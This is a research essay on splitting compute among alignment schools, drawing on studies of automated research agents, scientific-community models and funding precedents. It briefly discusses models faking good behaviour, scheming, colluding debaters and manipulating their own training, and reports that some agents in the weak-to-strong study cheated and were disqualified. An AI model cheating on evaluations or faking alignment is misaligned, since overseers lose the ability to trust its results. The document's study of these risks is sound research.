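Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from the hope that developers will combine several imperfect techniques in one system, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if the failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them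 fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that learns early to fake good behaviour.

The easiest techniques to adopt turned out to share almost all their weaknesses. These are training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation (a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor). Debate between AI systems is good at exposing a model that fakes good behaviour, but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which reads and edits a network's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, has the opposite strength and weakness. Every technique except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, depends on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. But Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, and companies would have little incentive to adopt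 it.

Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning from the literature, without experiments, and describe them as highly uncertain. Their verdicts do not cover agent foundations. They also note that some techniques may be incompatible, since debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process.

Even so, it is better to count schools by shared weaknesses than by name. Equal shares for the seven techniques would put 429 of 1,000 units into the three that learn from feedback. Dung and Mai sort the seven into three categories, and equal shares for those would give the feedback techniques 333 units. But debate and representation engineering share a category mainly because both have moderate costs, and their weaknesses are largely complementary. Separating them makes four groups and cuts the feedback techniques' share to 250. With either three or four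 groups, a training school would gain no units by splitting into one part for human ratings and one for AI ratings.

Research results, like techniques, can be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. If all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that all ten are unsound, and an eleventh paper of the same kind would not help. Bowkis and colleagues trace such shared errors to the agents, the human reviewers, and common methods and assumptions in the research.

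Separate reward models remove some of the correlation between the schools' errors, because agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. But the schools' agents may still share a base model, as all five of Gu and colleagues' agents did. In that case, agreement between interpretability agents and formal-guarantees agents is weaker evidence than it appears. The correlation can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once, whichever school's agents wrote it.

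An allocator could run different schools' agents on models from different developers. This would probably reduce the shared errors, though developers train on much of the same text. Some schools would also have to work with weaker agents.

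## What experiments and past programmes show about spreading effort

The splits worked out so far use invented credences and an assumed returns curve. They also assume that agents assigned different ideas will keep pursuing them, and that assigning ideas works better than letting every agent choose its own. Researchers at Anthropic tested the last two assumptions in 2026, on a problem where a computer can score success.

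### Nine agents with and without assigned directions

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a capable model when the only teacher available is a less capable one. It stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Their metric, the performance gap recovered (PGR), works like the one Ye and Benton used. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as a student trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on correct labels 80 per cent, a student that learns only from the teacher and reaches 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75.

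Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, posted findings to a shared forum, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as it liked. Unlimited submissions inflate the score, because agents can keep whatever happens to do well on the test data. Some agents also cheated, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

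Performance on new data is a fairer test. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human-tuned baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code.

Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. The summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe testing a different one, with a PGR of 0.78. This method corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's own preferences, which were too weak on the commercial data to help. The researchers suspect they elicited the preferences too crudely, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B.

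In the test of spreading effort, each agent in one team of nine received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as to use interpretability tools or to think about reweighting the training data. A second team of nine received no separate directions. The directed team improved faster and finished higher. Anthropic reports that the undirected team still reached almost triple the human baseline, which puts it somewhat below 0.69.

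Wen and colleagues then checked whether the teams really explored different things. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families: self-training (a model learns from labels it produced itself), ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary search and "other". At each step they measured how widely the agents were spread over the families, using Shannon entropy:

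H = −Σ s × log₂(s)

Here s is the share of agents working in a family. Nine agents in nine different families give an entropy of 3.17 bits. If six of them work on self-training and the other three are each in a family of their own, the entropy is 1.45 bits, and if all nine work in one family it is zero. The directed team stayed spread out, while the undirected team soon crowded into a few families such as self-training. Wen and colleagues call this crowding entropy collapse.

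During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents working from the pool did much worse than agents given vague directions. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate reduced this skew but did not remove it. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted compute that they would otherwise have moved to other ideas after the first bad results. Nobody checked these informal observations at full scale. If they hold up, an allocator should give a school's agents an agenda and let them choose their own projects.

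### Diversity in place of taste

Critics of automated research often say that models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether anyone needs taste "or just diversity". They add that a method that looks elegant on paper may do worse than simple self-distillation.

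How much taste matters depends on how many ideas an agent can test. Suppose that one idea in a hundred works when chosen at random, and one in twenty when chosen by someone with taste (both figures are invented). With 400 tests, random choice finds at least one working idea 98 per cent of the time, so taste hardly matters. With ten tests, random choice succeeds 10 per cent of the time and taste 40 per cent. In the weak-to-strong study, each training run took under two hours and was scored automatically. A proof about self-modifying agents might take weeks to check, so taste, or a reward model trained on it, matters much more in that school.

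The study is also weak evidence for dividing compute among schools. All nine directions were ways of raising the same score, and an agent whose direction was failing could read in the forum what had worked and borrow it. Agents from rival schools would not agree on the score. Wen and colleagues report only one team for each condition, so luck may account for part of the gap. Someone who knew the field wrote the list of directions, so it supplied information as well as variety. Giving all nine agents the same vague direction would have separated the two effects.

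### Later tests of breadth

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the nine-against-nine comparison, although the code is public. In the closest follow-up, a study by Chen and colleagues on fixing ten kinds of misbehaviour, breadth made little difference. According to Anthropic's full report, teams of five agents reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Their ideas stayed moderately diverse, but became slightly less so as the score kept rising. Most teams settled on one type of training. Of the methods proposed against sycophancy, 98 per cent had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers.

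Chen and colleagues also varied the starting points on the problem of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). The five agents in a team either chose their own ideas, all received the same idea from a human researcher, or each received a different human idea. Each kind of team ran seven times. Different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits of entropy against 1.5 for a shared idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run every kind of team was near 0.4 bits. The unguided teams finished highest, though by less than the margin of error.

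The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' agents all began by reading the same survey of published methods, which work fairly well for these failures, so an agent loses little by sticking to them. On the weak-to-strong problem, most of the known methods scored only around 0.2, so agents had much more to gain from trying others. Chen and colleagues also told agents to start from one specific idea and allowed them to abandon it, whereas Wen and colleagues gave vague directions.

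Requiring agents to pursue surprising ideas had mixed results. In two more runs, Chen and colleagues let an agent train a method only if a judge model rated the idea surprising. The winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human researchers' ideas. On sycophancy, the winning method beat the ordinary run's winner on the benchmarks but did worse in a separate audit of the model's behaviour in conversation. On power seeking, the winning method matched the ordinary run's winner on the benchmarks and did much better in the audit.

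Comparisons of whole systems are no more consistent. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, found that among agents running on the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. A later study under the same name, *FML-bench* (2026), ran six agents on 18 tasks after removing each one's own code editor and auxiliary tools, so that only the search strategy differed. The final score was then significantly associated with fast early convergence but not with the diversity of solutions. The wider explorers in the earlier study may have done better because they had better tools. The later study also found that greedy search, which always builds on the best result so far, tends to do better when improvements are easy to find, and that broader search tends to do better when they are rare. Chen and Wen's results fit this pattern, though two studies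 are limited evidence.

Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) show in *Fork-and-Flush* that a lack of breadth can limit results. They ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem. The runs levelled off at scores between 68 and 100, and the gaps remained after much more spending. When the researchers mapped the submitted programs by similarity, each run's programs stayed mostly within one region, which they call an idea basin.

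Their remedy is to start four agents, keep the best, and interrupt it after one-third and two-thirds of the budget. At each interruption, four copies take over its files with an empty chat history. Each copy works for about 6 per cent of the budget, and the best one continues. Over 13 tasks, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one long run on the same budget and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs sharing that budget. Dividing the budget among four separate runs gained little over a single run because each was too short to get far. Most of the gain came from branching out again from accumulated work. On a cryptanalysis task, the single long run beat both alternatives.

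Clearing the chat history raised scores about as much as branching did. On 11 of the tasks, a single run averaged 0.45, clearing alone 0.55, branching alone 0.57 and the two together 0.71. The agent's record of its own reasoning seems to keep it on the same approach, and a fresh copy that sees only the files sometimes interprets them differently. In one run on a shape-packing problem, three of the four fresh copies stayed with the solution they started from. The fourth moved about ten times further in its first submission than any single run had moved in one step after the early stage.

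Cai and colleagues also found that repeated attempts differ most when a model gets about half as far as a strong conventional solver. They tested three models on logic puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. Every run solved the easy puzzles, and every run failed in the same way on the hardest ones. If the same is true of research, assigning twenty agents to a school whose problems are far beyond them would produce twenty similar failures.

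Communication among agents can also narrow a search. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics and attributes the loss of variety mainly to how agents are connected and influence one another. Separating the agents does not fully restore variety. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that separate sessions with a language model produce less varied new-product ideas than separate people do. In *AutoScientists*, six agents worked without contact, and five of them found the same first improvement within two experiments. Duplicates used up about a third of the budget. The agents that got further ended with programs that could not be combined.

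Some contact therefore helps, provided that it does not make every agent follow the same lead. *AReaL-RSI* tested agents on speeding up code for graphics processors, and compared teams that shared findings and had specialised roles with teams that only shared findings. The specialised teams' code was faster in all seven comparisons, by 1.3 to 33.9 per cent. It was never more than 27.5 per cent faster than the code of fully independent agents, so in at least one case sharing alone produced slower code than no contact at all. When an agent hits an unsolved problem, the leader agent may pass it to only one other agent, so that the whole team doesn't chase the same doubtful diagnosis. The experiments did not measure the diversity of ideas, so the specialised roles may have helped for some reason other than keeping ideas diverse.

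### Models of scientific communities

Philosophers of science have asked for decades why scientists would not all choose the most promising approach. Kitcher's answer, in his 1990 paper, the source of the returns curve with a ceiling, is that they compete for a prize. Suppose ten chemists choose between methods A and B, only one of which can work. A's chance of success rises towards 60 per cent as people join, and B's rises towards 30 per cent. With n chemists, a method reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−0.3n) of its ceiling.

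If every chemist picks the better method, all ten join A and the community succeeds 57 per cent of the time. The best division, six on A and four on B, succeeds 71 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that each chemist wants to win the prize. Her chance of winning is her method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so when A is crowded she does better by joining B. The chemists settle at eight and two and succeed 68 per cent of the time. Selfish motives therefore recover most of the benefit, as long as each extra worker adds less than the last.

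Research agents mostly have no such motive. An agent asked for the idea most likely to work behaves like the chemists who all join A, and the undirected team's rush into self-training looks similar. An organisation that wants its agents to pursue different approaches therefore has to assign them.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. If two programmes both succeed, society gains little from the second success. A rule that rewarded every successful programme would draw too many researchers into the weaker one. Under the priority rule, researchers expect the stronger programme to finish first, so more of them join it. Spreading effort is therefore worth less when the approaches would produce the same result. This is only partly true of alignment, because a second working method could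 check the first or back it up.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2010) examines how scientific communities can give up a good approach too early. One example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. In Zollman's simulation, each scientist uses whichever of two methods currently looks better, records how often it works, and learns from the results of the colleagues she is connected to. If every scientist sees all the results, an unlucky run for the better method can make them all drop it at once, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer connections, some scientists don't see the unlucky results in time and keep using the better method. Less connected communities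 settle on the better method more often, but take longer.

Strong prior opinions have the same protective effect in the model, but combining them with sparse connections is harmful because the community stays divided long after the evidence should have settled the matter. The schools of alignment may well have both strong prior opinions and sparse connections.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that sparsely connected communities have an advantage only in a small range of cases, when the methods are nearly equal, scientists collect few data, or the community is small. In the simulations Zollman started from, the methods' success rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, and a scientist who runs 1,000 trials has a standard error about sixteen times that. In easier problems, full communication is faster and about as reliable. Questions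 such as whether good behaviour in tests carries over to more capable systems are probably hard cases, since hardly any decisive data exist.

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulate research as a search over a landscape in which each point is an approach and its height is the importance of what it would reveal. "Followers" move towards nearby approaches that others have tried with success, and "mavericks" avoid approaches that anyone has tried. Mavericks found far more, and adding a few of them made a population of followers more productive. Many people took this to show that science needs a mixture of temperaments.

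*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) identified errors that undermined the demonstration and showed that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. It also found reasons to doubt that copying others helps in more rugged landscapes. *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma, 2015) pointed out that the original model, taken literally, implies that everyone should be a maverick, which is not a division of labour. Thoma rebuilt the model with more realistic moves and found a benefit from mixing explorers with people who develop known approaches, provided that scientists can switch approaches fairly freely and know what others are doing. An allocator that locks agents into a school and hides the other schools' results would meet neither condition.

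### Two programmes with known outcomes

Historical cases add real stakes and money, but people choose them knowing how they ended. Advocates of spreading effort cite neural networks, which most AI researchers once neglected, and the bacterium that causes ulcers. Opponents could cite the Apollo programme, which compared several ways of landing on the Moon, chose one in 1962 and put its whole effort into it.

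Operation Warp Speed, the United States programme for Covid-19 vaccines, began in May 2020. Moncef Slaoui, its scientific head, and Matthew Hepburn described the plan that year in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines*. The programme would back two candidates in each of four vaccine technologies, to guard against failures of safety, efficacy, manufacturing or scheduling. By August 2020 the government had awarded large contracts for six candidates.

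| Technology | Developer | Early awards, $ billion | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | 1.95 | Authorised December 2020 |
| Messenger RNA | Moderna | 2.48 | Authorised December 2020 |
| Harmless virus as carrier | Johnson & Johnson | 1.46 | Authorised February 2021, restricted in 2022 |
| Harmless virus as carrier | AstraZeneca | 1.2 | Never authorised |
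| Protein | Novavax | 1.6 | Authorised July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | 2.1 | Never authorised |

The fourth technology used a weakened virus that can still multiply. Merck had two candidates of this kind and abandoned both in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses. About $3.3 billion of the roughly $10.8 billion in the table went to vaccines that Americans never received. Pfizer's contract was only an advance purchase, so the government would have paid nothing if that vaccine had failed.

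In May 2020, no regulator had ever approved a messenger-RNA vaccine, whereas protein vaccines had a long record. Backing only protein vaccines would have delayed the first authorised vaccine by 19 months, to July 2022, unless the extra money had sped up their development. Backing only messenger RNA would have been cheaper and just as fast, but nobody could have known that at the time.

Vaccines that used the same technology also mostly had similar outcomes. Both messenger-RNA vaccines succeeded within a week of each other, both vaccines with a harmless carrier virus caused the same rare clotting disorder, both protein vaccines were late, and both of Merck's failed. The eight candidates were therefore closer to four independent bets than eight. The second candidate in each pair mostly protected against one company's mistakes and provided extra doses.

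Alignment research lacks three features of the vaccine programme. Every candidate vaccine faced the same test, which was whether vaccinated people fell ill less often than people given a placebo. Results came within months. The government could fund nearly every serious candidate in full, so backing one hardly reduced the money for another.

Alzheimer's research is the usual example of a field that concentrated too much. The amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, soon became the leading view. It holds that the disease starts with the build-up of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid in the brain. In a 2022 article in *Science*, Charles Piller reported that the US National Institutes of Health spent about $1.6 billion that year on projects that mentioned amyloid, about half of its Alzheimer's budget. In 2019 Sharon Begley reported in the health news site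 STAT that researchers with other ideas said believers in the hypothesis had kept them out of grants, journals and conferences for decades. Over the same period, a series of drugs aimed at amyloid failed.

Defenders of the hypothesis point to genetics. Mutations that increase the production of harmful amyloid cause early Alzheimer's in some families. People with Down's syndrome carry an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and they often develop the disease young. A rare mutation that reduces amyloid protects its carriers. In *The Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease at 25 Years* (2016), Dennis Selkoe and Hardy argue that the failed trials treated people too late, used doses that were too low or had other design flaws. Some trials had enrolled many patients who turned out to have no amyloid build-up.

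Later results showed that the leading school was at least partly right, though the benefit to patients after three decades of research is small. In a trial of 1,795 people published in 2023, lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27 per cent over 18 months. That amounts to 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice the difference. About one in eight people on the drug had brain swelling on their scans.

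Nobody knows whether spreading effort more widely would have done better, because nobody can observe the drugs that the other half of the field would have found with more money. Alternatives to amyloid drugs have also disappointed in trials, including several antibodies against tau, another protein that accumulates in the disease, and the diabetes drug semaglutide, which failed in Novo Nordisk's large trials in 2025. Amyloid's share of the money is also not extreme. The estimate of half is too high because it counts every project that mentions amyloid, and it is still less than the 62 per cent of researchers that training and oversight has among the four alignment schools, by rough head counts. The rejected grants that Begley's sources describe are stronger evidence of a problem, because they suggest that supporters of the leading view were deciding what its rivals received.

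## Reserving a share for minority schools

A reserved share is a minimum part of the budget that a school keeps regardless of the allocator's current estimates. In Alzheimer's research, a reserved share for the alternatives to amyloid would have kept some grant money out of the leading school's control. The drawback is that the allocator uses some compute on work it considers less likely to succeed.

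### Reasons for a floor

The chance that the credences are wrong is a weaker reason for reserving a share than it sounds. An allocator who thinks agent foundations deserves between 5 and 15 per cent, with no reason to lean either way, should act on 10 per cent, because only the average affects the expected output of a single decision. A reserved share helps if the credences are biased against small schools, which they may well be, since head counts and reputations both favour whatever is already popular. It also helps an allocator who can't defend any average.

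If an allocator gives a bad school too much compute, the school's agents publish weak results and people notice. But a good school that gets no compute produces no results that could reveal the allocator's mistake.

Expertise is also slow to rebuild. An organisation can restart research agents in minutes, but it may need years to replace the people who can judge their work. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI then brought in two main outside groups, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. Redwood does not belong to one of the smallest schools, but a funder that began hiring in July could not have had such a team ready that summer.

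### What a floor costs

In the running example, the allocator has credences of 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent and ρ is 0.5. The table shows the best split of 1,000 units for several values of the floor, the minimum number of units each school must receive.

| Floor | Training and oversight | Interpretability | Formal guarantees | Agent foundations | Expected output | Output if agent foundations is right |
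|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 725 | 181 | 65 | 29 | 18.6 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 709 | 177 | 64 | 50 | 18.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 640 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 18.3 | 10.0 |
| 150 | 550 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 17.8 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 17.1 | 14.1 |

A floor of 100 units lowers expected output by about 1.4 per cent, from 0.587 to 0.579 of what the whole budget would produce in the right school. If agent foundations turns out to be right, the floor nearly doubles output, from 0.170 to 0.316 on the same scale.

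If the other three schools keep their proportions, this floor raises expected output whenever the true credence in agent foundations is above about 15 per cent. Estimates of that credence from the sources compared earlier range from 2 per cent (head counts) to 23 per cent (average promise scores). At 2 per cent the floor would lower expected output by 3.5 per cent, and at 23 per cent it would raise it by 2.7 per cent.

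The price rises steeply with ρ, because units taken from the favourite are worth more when its returns diminish slowly.

| ρ | Output lost with a floor of 50 | Output lost with a floor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.67 | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |

The loss also rises with the number of schools. Suppose that several small schools split the last 10 per cent of credence equally, instead of agent foundations holding all of it, and that each gets a floor of 100 units at ρ = 0.5. The loss is 6 per cent with a total of five schools, 12 per cent with six and 26 per cent with eight. An allocator can limit the loss by capping the total it reserves. If the four smallest of six schools share 200 units, the loss falls from 12 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but each of the four gets only 50 units.

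These figures cover a single round of spending, so they leave out the value of evidence for later rounds. Suppose that 100 units would give agent foundations, if it is right, an even chance of a result that convinces everyone, and that 29 units would give it no chance. Allowing for the possibility that the school is wrong, the probability of such a result with 100 units is 5 per cent. After a convincing result, the allocator would give the school the whole budget in the next round, producing 31.6 units of output instead of the 5.4 under the old split. The expected gain is 0.05 × 26.2, or 1.3 units, five times the 0.26 lost to the floor in the first round. If the chance of a convincing result were one in ten, the expected gain from one more round would only match that loss. Agent foundations is probably closer to that case, so a floor makes most sense when many rounds remain.

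### Open Philanthropy's buckets

The closest precedent is a 2018 plan by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own criteria for grants. It chose this approach because it expected that judging all grants on any single scale would send nearly all the money to one worldview. More than half would probably go to work on the long-term future. Policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for about five years.

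A further 10 per cent or so would go to "straightforward charity", meaning gifts that plainly help people in need without exotic reasoning. This was a minimum, so Open Philanthropy would add money only if the other buckets sent less than 10 per cent to such work. Half of the 10 per cent had to go out steadily, as 5 per cent of each year's giving, and the other half could wait for a better moment. On this basis, Open Philanthropy allocated $75 million for 2017 to the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates charities by their evidence.

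Under the plan, staff would also compare each grant with the last dollar spent in the same bucket, and no longer with grants in other buckets. Open Philanthropy defended this with a hypothetical case in which campaigns for hens do the equivalent of improving five years of human life per dollar, and ordinary health grants improve one year for $500. A rare health grant then appears that improves two years per dollar. On a single scale the hen campaigns still rank higher, although the new grant does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as other health grants. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway. It added that the first money spent on any worldview might be a similar opportunity, since it pays for the staff who find the best grants.

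By 2021 the buckets had become part of the organisation's structure. Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO* describes two chief executives who both report to the board, one responsible for work on the long-term future and the other for global health and wellbeing. It also describes a separate test for grants on each side.

The sizes were less stable. Berger and Oehlsen (2023) explain in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years* that the organisation reconsidered the division between the two sides because its available assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It had committed $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022, but committed only $300 million in total for the next three years. It also raised the return it required of health and wellbeing grants by more than two-thirds.

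The cut fell on GiveWell partly because other donors could make up the difference. GiveWell expected $421 million from them in 2024, up from about $117 million five years earlier, so its best projects would be funded despite the cut. Inside the organisation, about 75 per cent of the health and wellbeing spending planned for 2024 had already been promised to the staff who ran each programme. These promises seem to have protected budgets better than the buckets did. An allocator who wants a minimum share to last through a bad year should probably promise it to named people for several years.

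Smaller lines of work inside the buckets had little protection. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money, withdrew from several that together made up less than 5 per cent of annual grants. It wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had time for, and doesn't appear to have withdrawn because of poor results. It also declined to fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which staff had hoped to explore, but by October 2025 it was open to that work again.

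Total giving grew by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, according to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. GiveWell reports that $175 million is set aside for its recommendations in 2026. That amount would fall below the old 10 per cent floor only if total giving passed $1.75 billion. But straightforward charity is no longer a separate category. Coefficient Giving now lists four worldviews (global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals). Scientific research, which had its own bucket in 2018 for practical reasons, has become one of them.

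### Neural networks at CIFAR

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is mostly publicly funded, is the usual example of an institution that backed an unpopular school and was right. Geoffrey Hinton became a CIFAR fellow in 1987, when most AI researchers doubted that artificial neural networks would lead anywhere. According to CIFAR's own account, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a programme on neural networks in 2004, and Hinton led it for ten years.

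CIFAR gave the programme about $10 million over those ten years, or about $1 million a year. That would be roughly 5 per cent of CIFAR's core budget, which a Government of Canada (2022) evaluation puts at about $21 million a year, though the budget may have been smaller in 2004. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, took 28 students, and more than 2,700 people have attended since. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, another early member, shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

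Mel Silverman, who recommended the programme, had trained as a physician. Most computer scientists at the time dismissed neural networks, so a computer scientist in his position would probably have turned the group down. This supports letting someone outside the dominant school decide who gets a reserved share. The length of the grant probably also helped, because neural networks did not win over most AI researchers until about 2012.

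But one success doesn't show how often funding unpopular groups works, because the ones that came to nothing are forgotten. Sandusky notes that Canada's science and engineering research council had supported Hinton too, so CIFAR wasn't his only source of money. The 2012 breakthrough also depended on graphics processors and large collections of labelled pictures from outside the programme. CIFAR may mainly have kept a group together until these were available.

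### Funders of alignment research

The Alignment Project is probably the largest public funder of alignment research that invites a wide range of schools. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including CIFAR. It offered grants of up to £1 million in fields such as complexity theory, game theory, learning theory, cryptography and interpretability. This particularly helps the formal guarantees school, since much of its research is about when an oversight procedure provably succeeds. But the project did not set aside money for any one field, so a small field receives only the grants its proposals win.

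Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety in early 2025, planning to spend about $40 million over five months. Most of the areas involved experiments on language models, with some room for theory. Even with a broad call, reviewers decide what to fund, and they may share the majority's view of what a good proposal looks like.

An earlier case shows that a small grant can keep a school going long enough to produce evidence that changes a funder's mind, though later evidence may be less favourable. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then the main home of agent foundations, despite strong reservations about its research. The following year it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had very favourably reviewed the institute's work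 on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The institute later judged that its main newer line of research had largely failed, and in 2024 it parted with its agent-foundations team to concentrate on policy and public communication.

A funder that supports many small agendas can also end all of them at once by changing its mind. After the withdrawals of 2024, Open Philanthropy itself described such heavy reliance on one funder as a structural risk. Minority schools would face the same risk if a single organisation divided its own compute among the schools.

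### Setting the terms

The floor should at least pay for the smallest experiment that could change the allocator's mind. Suppose interpretability researchers claim that a new method finds a hidden fault in half of all test models, while the existing method finds it in 30 per cent. The allocator would need about 90 test models for each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each test costs half a unit, an invented figure, the experiment costs 90 units. A school with a floor of 50 units could not afford it in one round, but could if the allocator let it save unspent units.

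Before funding a minority school, the allocator should write down which result would raise its credence in the school's approach, and by how much. If the share can't fund work that could produce such a result, it only preserves expertise, and the school needs salaries more than compute.

Compute alone may be the wrong thing to reserve. By the earlier estimate, agent foundations has enough people to review only 28 units of agents' work, so 72 of its 100 reserved units would produce papers that nobody reviews. Its experts also have to spend time on its reward model. A sensible floor would therefore combine compute, rating hours and reviewers' pay, and let the school exchange one for another.

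The school should choose its own projects with its own reward model. If the allocator chose them with the favourite's model, agent foundations would receive its 100 units only for work that the favourite already likes. The allocator therefore has to accept some grants it thinks are poor. Open Philanthropy gave staff a good deal of freedom within their budgets, and Berger and Oehlsen wrote that its leaders expected to approve some grants they believed fell below the required return. One common judge could still check every school's work for invented results and misreported literature.

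Deciding which schools qualify is harder. Chappell (2024) argues in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* that Open Philanthropy's list of worldviews did not do a good job of justifying what the organisation actually funded. He thinks the list had to change to explain why ordinary global health charities should get substantial support when they compete with animal welfare and work on the long-term future. An allocator could likewise draw up a list of schools to fit the grants it already wanted to make.

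To avoid that, it could set conditions before anyone applies. A school would need a reward model that stays separate under the merging test, a way of succeeding that doesn't depend on the favourite being right, and several outsiders who put its chance of being right above some minimum, such as 3 per cent. Requiring outsiders excludes a lone enthusiast, but it could also have excluded neural networks when they were out of favour, so the minimum should be low.

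A school no longer needs a floor once its computed share rises above that floor, and a school that other funders adequately support can give its floor up, much as GiveWell's growth justified a smaller commitment. The allocator should also end the share once a school has had enough money to run the test it named and the test has failed. It should reduce the share over a few years, as Open Philanthropy planned to do with its cuts, so that people can move and leave usable records. Until the share ends, the rule that moves compute between rounds must not take the school below its floor.

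### Signs of trouble

If each school has a floor of 100 units, a school can get 200 by splitting in two, so the problem of counting schools discussed earlier returns. Two applicants that share staff, or that the merging test would combine, are probably one school. The allocator can remove most of the incentive to split by fixing the total reserved and making the new schools share their parent's floor until the next review.

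It is harder to tell a slow agenda from a dead one. In a 1992 article, Hinton predicted that research on neural networks would "sooner or later" converge on the methods that evolution had found, and that many new applications would follow. A sceptic could fairly have objected that he gave no date, and a five-year limit from the start of his fellowship would have ended his support that same year. A lack of breakthroughs is therefore weak evidence that an agenda is dead. It is more worrying if a school keeps postponing its own intermediate tests, attracts no newcomers, or has a reward model whose scores rise while outsiders' ratings stay flat.

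A share can also be too small to use. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2018 that some causes needed about $20 million a year before a funder could attract top staff and grantees. In a research school, the obvious signs are unspent compute, unread papers, and a budget that goes almost entirely to ratings and administration. If three small schools split 100 units of compute equally, each gets 33, and none can run the 90-unit experiment described above. The allocator would do better to pay all three schools' raters and reviewers continuously and give all 100 units to one school at a time.

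## Funding long shots within each school's share

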